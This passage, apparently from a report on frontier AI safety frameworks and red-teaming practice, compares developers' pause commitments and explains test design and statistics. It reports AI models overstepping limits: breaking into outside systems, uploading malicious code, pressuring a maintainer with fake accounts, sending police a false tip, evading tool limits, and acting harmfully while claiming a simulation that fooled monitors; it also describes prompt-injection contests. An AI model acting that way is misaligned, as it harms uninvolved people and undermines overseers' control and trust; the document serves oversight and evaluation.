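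| OpenAI | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on well-defended targets from a general goal | Automated tests, expert testing and an overall judgement | Halt development until it has specified a "Critical" safeguard standard; then apply safeguards | Both | It may lower its safeguards, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help with weapons to add expected harm on a severe scale | Reference scenarios, compared with a world without generative AI | Safeguards, with conditions for halting if they aren't ready | Both | Its use of some safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
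| Meta | "Uniquely" enables a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | Assessment against listed threat scenarios | Stop development if it cannot mitigate the risk | Both | Help that a rival already offers may no longer be unique |
| Microsoft | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled attacker | Qualitative judgement after in-depth tests | Safeguards, with conditions for halting if they aren't enough | Both | Information that is already public counts as low risk |
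| xAI | No ranked levels; answers restricted queries or is dishonest too often | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered; dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on a benchmark | Do not deploy | Release only | Not part of these criteria |

Meta's promise to stop is the plainest, but it depends heavily on the word "uniquely", which raises the moving-baseline problem again. If a rival releases a model that gives an attacker the same help, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the attack, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

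OpenAI's clause on rivals includes more protections. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. First it must confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

### How the promises to pause have changed

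GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy firmly committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

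Anthropic (2026) replaced this with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strict standards are in the second group, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

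Two binding commitments to delay remain, both in an appendix about competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
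- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good.

This leaves out the case where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, or where Anthropic can't tell how careful the others are. In that case Anthropic may pause but doesn't have to. After readers asked about the wording, Anthropic added a clarification in April 2026 that it can still pause whenever it thinks that's appropriate, which any company can do with or without a policy.

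Smaller edits can matter too. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. The company said the main threat at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from theft by a few employees. That argument is plausible, but the timing raises the question of whether Anthropic could have met the original standard.

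OpenAI has kept a rule on halting development but changed how it works. Under the 2023 beta, it could continue developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was High or lower. In version 2, it replaced the separate post-safeguard score with a judgment of whether the safeguards were sufficient. It also added the clause on rivals and a rule that it must halt further development at Critical until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can satisfy that rule by writing the standard. It also still has a wider duty to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, but it judges for itself whether it has done so.

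The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties classifies almost the same cyber ability as "Tier 3". It does not explicitly require the company to halt development at that tier. It allows the company to approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that otherwise development may not continue. The duty not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk is much clearer, so a California regulator would probably find the deployment rule easier to enforce than the development rule.

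### What the frameworks scored

METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. These counts don't measure how firm the conditions are.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from the method of Campos and colleagues and cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible. Each of the 780 scores comes with the relevant quotations, the reasoning behind it and a suggestion for improvement.

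The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing commitments would have scored 75 per cent and the median was 20 per cent.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies kept discretion over whether to stop development, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". It was also often unclear who would make the final decision or could veto it. Campos and colleagues' rule leaves no such discretion, because it requires development to go on hold when safeguards fall short.

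The thresholds were also vague. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. This could weaken SB 53 because, as Stelling and colleagues note, it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

The study has limits, most of which it acknowledges. It scored documents, so a careless company with a well-written framework would score higher than a careful company with a badly written one. The scoring also required judgement, and two of the scorers, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, had helped write the method used as the standard. The study published the reasons for all 780 scores, so other people can check them for bias.

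The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic ranked first in December 2025 and removed its general commitment to pause less than three months later. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies' commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. They recommend that companies publish a log of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic does this, so outsiders can trace its revisions in detail.

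### When an exact number is a weak limit

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, avoided vague wording. Stelling and colleagues quote two of its criteria for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, and its rate of dishonesty on a benchmark must be below 1 in 2. Anyone with access to the model and the tests could check whether it passes, and a clear failure would be hard to explain away.

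But a pass says little about the risk. Suppose a model answers 5 per cent of restricted queries, just over the limit, and each attempt is independent. The chance that an attacker gets at least one answer in *n* attempts is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 51 per cent after 14 attempts and 90 per cent after 45. A person could type that many in an afternoon, and a program could send them in seconds. A model slightly under the limit would do almost as badly. In practice attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse some questions every time, but attackers also learn from each refusal and change their wording.

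The rate also gives every query equal weight. If a model answers 40 of 1,000, it passes whether those 40 concern facts found in any textbook or the hardest step in making a pathogen. Small samples make the rate imprecise, too. A model that answers 9 of 200 test queries scores 4.5 per cent and passes, although its true rate could plausibly be between about 2 and 8 per cent.

The limit on dishonesty is weaker still. The benchmark checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, and a model that did so 49 times in 100 would pass. Even a very low rate of dishonesty would be limited evidence about loss of control, the risk the criterion is meant to address. A model could do well on the test and still deceive people when the truth would lead them to retrain it or shut it down. The test would also fail a model that lies often but can't do much harm.

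xAI could have kept the precision and chosen better quantities. For example, it could have set a separate and much lower limit for the most dangerous questions, or a minimum number of hours that a skilled tester must spend before getting a harmful answer. Either would still need a link to a stated level of harm, or the company would have no answer to someone who asks why the limit is 1 in 20 and not 1 in 200.

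### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" cyber threshold

OpenAI's top threshold, Critical, had its first real test in August 2026. Evaluations over a few days showed that Astra, an unreleased model, had become much better at coding and hacking. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all use of the model and tightened its test environments. *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) described the pause as one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security. OpenAI also delayed the wider release, according to *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026).

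On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. The company concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Experts who tested the model saw it find new flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and build working attacks from them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). A skilled researcher can need weeks to find one such flaw in a well-maintained browser and about as long again to turn it into a complete attack, according to a Korean-language analysis, *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026).

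OpenAI released the model to some organisations two days later as GPT-6 Astra. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited this version to defensive security work and planned to open the more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. In November OpenAI added *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for security teams that it trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical.

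OpenAI mostly followed its framework, and in one respect it was stricter than the text. The rules for Critical apply once a model reaches the threshold, but OpenAI acted when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached it. It lost some time and accepted bad publicity because of uncertain evidence, which is what a safety margin is supposed to make a company do.

Whether OpenAI met the requirement to halt development is harder to judge. Under version 2, it must halt further development at Critical until it has specified a standard for safeguards. In August it paused only the work that fell short of its new security requirements and continued to evaluate the model. It also postponed its largest reinforcement-learning run. If Astra was already at Critical on August 7, then on a strict reading all further development should have stopped until OpenAI had specified the standard. OpenAI could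 answer that it had not yet reached a conclusion about the model, and that when it did, it described the safeguards such a model needs. Both readings are defensible because the framework doesn't specify what to do in the weeks between suspecting that a model is at Critical and confirming it.

Timing is a more serious weakness. The model had already shown the ability described in the threshold when OpenAI discovered that some of its internal work was not secure enough. To comply fully with a rule that requires safeguards during development, a company has to strengthen its security before its model crosses the threshold.

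The release was allowed under OpenAI's framework, which lets the company release a "Critical" model if its safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. An important safeguard had also weakened at a bad time, though OpenAI had others, including limits on access. In August, OpenAI said it would expand its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. According to InfoQ, the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, then recorded a substantial decline in how well such monitoring works.

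### Anthropic and the pace of AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be reached in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically. Anthropic considers acceleration dramatic if it observes or expects progress at twice the usual rate, AI's contribution to research is plausibly a substantial cause, and further acceleration is likely if the trend continues.

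In Anthropic's example, the effective scale of training grows ninefold in a normal year, because computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of growth into one, so the scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress, because research also depends on other things, such as the supply of chips.

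Anthropic revised this definition in July 2026. To meet the threshold, the rate of progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI began to contribute much. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved progress from its earlier best, but AI tripled that slower rate. Progress would then be only 1.5 times the earlier best, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that progress in such a case might continue at a steady pace, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. That makes sense as a definition of runaway improvement, but people could come to depend heavily on AI for research, which would create opportunities for sabotage, without triggering the threshold. The policy has a separate category for that risk.

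Anthropic disclosed the crossing in the prospectus for its public share offering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two amended versions. In the first, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, filed on November 10, it wrote that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had stated in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

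Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

At this point, the policy demanded a good deal of work but not a pause. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious research on security, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and records of all critical AI development, which AI then searches for problems. It also calls for an internal team that is better at defeating the company's safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. Some of this was ready in time. The company had launched the security projects by April, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety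 Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal for the internal team on October 6, almost three months early, for its protections against biological weapons.

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even top-tier states couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, that its own staff couldn't misuse them, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic didn't promise to meet this standard unilaterally.

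Anthropic must obtain an external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that has crossed this threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed it based on expected progress, but no individual model has, that duty may not apply yet. Anthropic commissions outside reviews anyway, but it would be better if the policy stated that this kind of crossing triggers the same duties.

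On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

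These steps go beyond what the policy required. Anthropic must delay in two situations, and neither clearly applied, because Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and there was no strong evidence that all of them had contained the risk. The company chose to delay anyway, and focused on security and alignment, the two subjects that come first in its recommendations for the industry.

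Anthropic's actions match its policy well partly because the 2026 policy required less than the 2025 one. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to show that its safeguards kept the risk acceptable before training a model capable of catastrophic harm. The 2026 policy let the company decide whether to delay, for how long, and what progress would be enough to resume, so someone who thinks six weeks is too short can't cite a provision that it broke.

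Anthropic has recognised part of this gap. In a roadmap dated October 19, it said that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development, and it planned to produce a framework for this by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If it meets that date, it will produce the framework about two months after announcing that it had crossed its threshold for pace.

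## Planning a red-teaming exercise

A capability threshold is only useful if someone has tried hard to find out whether the model has reached it. Developers do much of this work by red-teaming. EU law requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, and NIST and Berkeley recommend it, but none specifies how many hours it must take or what access testers must have. Red-teaming can therefore mean anything from two employees typing rude questions into a chatbot for an afternoon, which would give a developer no grounds for going ahead, to a team of virologists and security researchers spending two months with several versions of the model.

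### Start from a decision

The plan should name a decision that the result could change. In the worked example on weapons, the developer had to stop if novices using the model produced a workable attack plan 30 per cent of the time. The testers therefore knew what question to answer, what to measure and what result would count as a pass.

The developer should also decide in advance whether to compare the threshold with the average or with the upper end of the confidence interval. If 84 of 300 novices succeed, the average of 28 per cent is below the threshold, but the upper end, about 33 per cent, is above it.

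A trial like this needs precautions because, if the model does help, some participants will have learned something dangerous. Testers can vet the participants and substitute a harmless task of similar difficulty. The Berkeley Profile's guidance on human subjects also calls for informed consent.

Red-teamers can look for dangerous abilities, try to defeat safeguards, or study how the model itself behaves. These tasks need different set-ups, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

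| Purpose | Example of a question | Safeguards | How a reassuring result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dangerous abilities | Can novices plan an attack with the model that they could not plan alone? | Off | Testers gave up too early, or the model held back |
| Testing safeguards | How long does a skilled person need to get a forbidden answer? | On, as users will meet them | Testers tried only approaches the developer already knew |
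| Testing the model's conduct | If the model cannot finish a task within the rules, does it stop? | Off to see what the model does, on to see whether monitors catch it | The model recognised the test |

A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still know the answers, and anyone who steals the weights can remove the refusals. A model may also behave badly when nobody is trying to misuse it, so tests of its behavior should include ordinary tasks. In 2026, Anthropic found such a gap in its own testing, which had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The company has since added one.

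### Who should do the testing

Barrett and colleagues list the subjects that several frontier developers promised to test before release: biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. No single team knows all of these well. A biologist can tell a workable laboratory procedure from one that only sounds plausible, but most engineers can't. Cyber tests need people who have found flaws in real software, and tests for loss of control need researchers who can build tasks that give a model a reason and an opportunity to cheat. Some weapons questions also need government specialists, because the knowledge needed to judge an answer may be secret.

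Subject-matter experts should work alongside people who know language models well. A virologist who has rarely used one may mistake the first refusal or muddled answer for the limit of what the model can do.

Internal testers know the model and can start early, while external testers have less to gain from a launch. Anthropic uses both. Barrett and colleagues recommend partnering with independent organisations and keeping red teams separate enough from the model's developers to give relatively unbiased assessments. They also repeat NIST's advice to check whether testers have the independence, standing and resources to do the job.

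An outside firm that gets most of its income from one developer is not fully independent, because it has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. The contract can reduce this problem by setting a fee that does not depend on the result, letting the testers choose some of the tests, and allowing them to publish their conclusions after a check for security-sensitive details. The testers' report should go to someone who doesn't run the product team.

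Anthropic's 2026 agreement with METR is a useful template, although it covers an investigation of past incidents rather than pre-release testing. Anthropic gave METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only by mutual consent. Anthropic could therefore refuse an extension, but it says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

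Barrett and colleagues also recommend bounties, which pay outsiders for problems they find, and a safe harbour, which protects researchers who test in good faith. Bounties reach people the developer would not have thought to hire. But these people usually see only the public version, often after release, so a bounty can't replace the main exercise.

### Access and effort

Testers with only the public chat window can test how well the safeguards hold up against customers. To measure the model's abilities, testers need a version without safeguards and, ideally, permission to give it tools, train it further and read its reasoning. The reasoning can help them tell whether the model failed a task because it lacked the knowledge or because it didn't try.

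Barrett and colleagues advise developers to test an early version of the model before additional fine-tuning, and then the final version, since fine-tuning can introduce new weaknesses. Developers of open-weight models also need to test how easily others could remove the safeguards.

Testers must know exactly which safeguards are on. In June 2026, AI researchers protested that Anthropic had limited what its Claude Fable 5 model would do for AI development without telling users (Fortune, 2026). The company apologized and called invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Hidden limits are a worse problem for outside evaluators than for customers. A tester who doesn't know about such a limit could record a weak answer as a lack of ability, and the developer could then conclude that the model is below a threshold it has already passed.

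Elicitation is the work testers do to get the best performance a model is capable of. They can rewrite instructions, add tools, give the model more time and let it try repeatedly. Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can keep the one that works. A model that solves a hacking task 10 per cent of the time has about a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.

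The plan should set out how much of this work testers will do and when they may stop. A sensible rule is to continue until more effort no longer raises the score. If the score rose from 40 to 52 per cent in the last week of testing, the testers have not found the model's limit and should state this in the report.

Barrett and colleagues quote a 2023 Anthropic guideline that subject and model experts together need 100 hours or more in each field. That now looks like a bare minimum, because in the Anthropic hacking tests that went wrong, the model actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in a single run, and someone has to read the record afterwards.

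A developer might plan 300 hours of red-teaming each for biology, cyber and loss of control. At $250 an hour, the 900 hours would cost $225,000, far less than a frontier training run. Six full-time testers would need about four weeks, so the developer has to schedule a month for testing before it announces a launch date.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a forbidden answer, and all of them fail. The safeguard may still let some requests through. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is:

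(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If a model fails in 1 per cent of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is about 5 per cent. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials without a failure approximates this upper bound. To get the bound down to 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

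| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Failures a day at that rate, with a million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 10 |

Even with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a million attempts a day would produce 100 failures, which is far too many if the answers concern weapons.

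The trials also have to be independent. If testers ask 30 questions ten times each, and the model nearly always responds to a given question the same way, the 300 trials provide little more information than 30 would. The upper bound on the failure rate is then close to 10 per cent. To get a much lower bound, testers need many different questions.

Reading 30,000 answers by hand is impractical, since it would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. Programs can generate the questions and grade the answers, and Barrett and colleagues cite DeepMind's use of one language model to test another. But an automated grader also makes mistakes. If it misses one failure in five, the testers need 37,500 clean trials instead of 30,000. People should check a sample of its grades, including answers it passed.

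The grader should also judge a model's actions separately from its explanation of them. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning, it found that they would have missed the most serious of its hacking incidents because they accepted the model's statement that it was in a simulation.

Red-teaming works best when people and programs take turns. A specialist finds a weakness, a program tries thousands of variations to see how widespread it is, and the specialist then examines the unusual results.

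### Why attackers are not random trials

The 3-divided-by-*n* rule assumes that real attempts resemble the test questions. This is reasonable for accidents. If testers sample questions that ordinary users ask, they should be able to estimate how often those users will run into a failure.

Attackers choose what to try and share what works. If only one wording in 10,000 gets past a safeguard, the first person to find it can reuse and publish it, and the safeguard may then fail nearly every time someone copies it. A developer's report of "fewer than 1 failure in 10,000" therefore gives very little information about how well the safeguard withstands deliberate attacks.

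Effort is a better measure when the risk comes from attackers. Suppose ten skilled testers spend 100 hours each without success. By the same rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that testers like them would succeed fewer than 3 times in 1,000 hours. If 2,000 attackers then spend five hours each, that is 10,000 hours of effort, and the test result is compatible with as many as 30 successes.

This calculation also has weak points, because it assumes that attackers are no more skilled than the testers and that the hundredth hour of effort is no more productive than the first. But using it requires the developer to state how much effort it expects attackers to make, and outsiders can dispute that number.

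### Keeping the test from doing harm

A capability test often involves instructing a model without safeguards to do something dangerous, so the test needs containment. Barrett and colleagues recommended in January 2025 that developers use sandboxes and limit internet access for agents with hazardous capabilities.

Anthropic describes four incidents, reported in 2026, in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company and the partner had misunderstood each other. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the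 model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic considers the models' conduct misaligned, but also believes it would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A test has to be safe even if the model being tested is reckless.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, is good evidence that hacking tests aren't the only ones that need this much care. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that a token or fee was meant to restrict, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. The detailed cases came from everyday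 work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). In most of them, Claude couldn't finish the task as set and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents. That seems fair, but some were still serious for the people involved. In one, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, writing "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The model sent the tip in July. Anthropic told the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). The police called the delay in detecting and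 reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...", October 2026).

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, Europa Press reported in *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Сизов writes in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026) that the cut-off will last until the company is confident that it can control its agents.

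The suspension makes tests less realistic. Customers will use these agents on the live internet, and a test without it can't fully show how they behave there. Testers can build copies of websites, but a model may notice. When Anthropic recreated one of the hacking incidents in a simulation, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would have done on a real network. The suspension was still the correct decision, because an uncontained test can harm people who never agreed to take part, and that is more serious than giving the developer worse information.

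A plan for a contained test should cover at least these points:

- The network blocks outside connections by default, and someone tries to get out before the model arrives.
- One named person, either at the developer or at the testing firm, is responsible for confirming this.
- The instructions state the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network.
- If a test really needs a live website, the owner has agreed to it, and the model can reach nothing else.
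- A monitor can stop the run immediately, and a person is on duty to respond.
- The testers know whom to tell, and how quickly, if something gets out.

Clear instructions might have prevented some of the failures in the October report, according to the Korean-language summary, though Anthropic adds that users give models ambiguous tasks every day. Tests of a model's behavior therefore sometimes need deliberately vague instructions, and safety then depends on the network controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such control, a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

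Testers need to take the same care when they intentionally give a model internet access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, whose testers had given it that access on purpose.

### What to record, publish and withhold

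The testers should keep a record of every attempt, including the dull and unsuccessful ones, along with the exact model version, safeguards, tools and hours spent. The first review may miss something, and complete records make it possible to correct it later. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR, it discovered a set it had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned 481 million records and found no others as serious.

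The NIST advice that Barrett and colleagues reproduce adds two items that developers can easily leave out: metrics the team considered but didn't use, and risks it decided not to measure, with the reasons. If a team tried four hacking benchmarks and reported only the one with the lowest score, a reader needs to know about the other three.

The scope of a red-teaming exercise needs precise wording. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to say that red-teamers had tested one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. This matters because an attacker needs only one untested component. Publishing the correction in a change log was good practice.

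Developers should publish the question being tested, the pass mark, the kind of access testers had, the hours they spent, the result and any disagreement with the testers. They should withhold working attack methods and answers that would help someone build a weapon. They may also need to withhold the names of affected organisations, as Anthropic did in October because the organisations asked it to and to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. Because withholding details can also hide a weak test, an auditor or regulator should see the full version.

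### Signs of a token exercise

The number of days testers have with the model is often the easiest part of a plan to check. A tester who gets a model five days before launch can finish a few long runs but doesn't have time to improve the set-up, repeat the runs and write up the results. Barrett and colleagues cite a warning that shallow red-teaming can provide "a sense of false assurance", which may be worse than no test if the developer then relaxes other precautions.

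A missing pass mark is just as informative. If there is one, readers should check when it was set, because a limit set after the scores are known can be chosen to fit them.

Some red-teaming exercises look thorough but couldn't have found much. A developer can check for this by giving the testers an older model with a weakness that the developer knows about and they don't. If they miss it, their failure to find anything in the new model is only weak evidence that the new model is safe.

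Finally, the result must be able to delay the release. The testers don't need a veto, but someone who can postpone the release must receive their report before the decision and answer it in writing. If the report is due a week after the announced release date, the exercise can at most influence the next model.

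## What red-teaming results can and cannot show

If testers get a model to do something dangerous, they have proved that it can. If they fail, the model may be safe, or they may have lacked the time, skill or access to succeed. A developer can therefore stop because of a single verified success, but it needs to know a lot about how the testing was done before it treats failed attempts as a reason to continue.

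Bayes' rule shows how much a failure is worth. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that a model has a dangerous ability, and *d* the probability that the testers would find the ability if the model had it. If they find nothing, the probability that the model has it anyway is:

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent probability that a model has a dangerous ability. If testers who would find that ability 90 per cent of the time find nothing, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. If they would find it only 20 per cent of the time, it falls only to about 17 per cent. Jackson and colleagues describe updating risk estimates with red-team results in this way. It is hard to estimate how often testers would find an ability that is present. Giving them an older model with a known weakness provides a rough figure, but only for weaknesses of that kind.

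### What thousands of attackers found

Public contests show how much the result depends on who is testing. The security company Gray Swan ran one on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest and has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK government testing institutes. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and "no model came out clean", according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. This is strong evidence that those versions of the models were vulnerable, because more testing can't reverse the result.

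A larger contest ran from November 16 to 27, 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times, or 2.8 per cent of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If participants had divided their attempts evenly among the models, they would have broken even GPT-6.1 Terra's safeguards more than 600 times.

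Only 1,179 of the participants, about 26 per cent, broke a model. If a developer had picked five participants at random, there would have been about a 22 per cent chance (0.74⁵) that none of them had broken a model, even though the models had weaknesses. Many participants probably made only a few attempts, and a professional team should do better, but the number of testers alone is still a poor measure of how thorough an exercise was.

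### The investigation of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) learned much more from one bad result than from a count of successes. In late July 2026 it ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges and found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its incident report, which Willison (2026) quotes. Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

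During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator producing the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

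After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even after all 16 additions. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Someone who had only asked the model questions would have concluded that it understood the limits and would respect them.

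In these replays, six of the seven models often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap.

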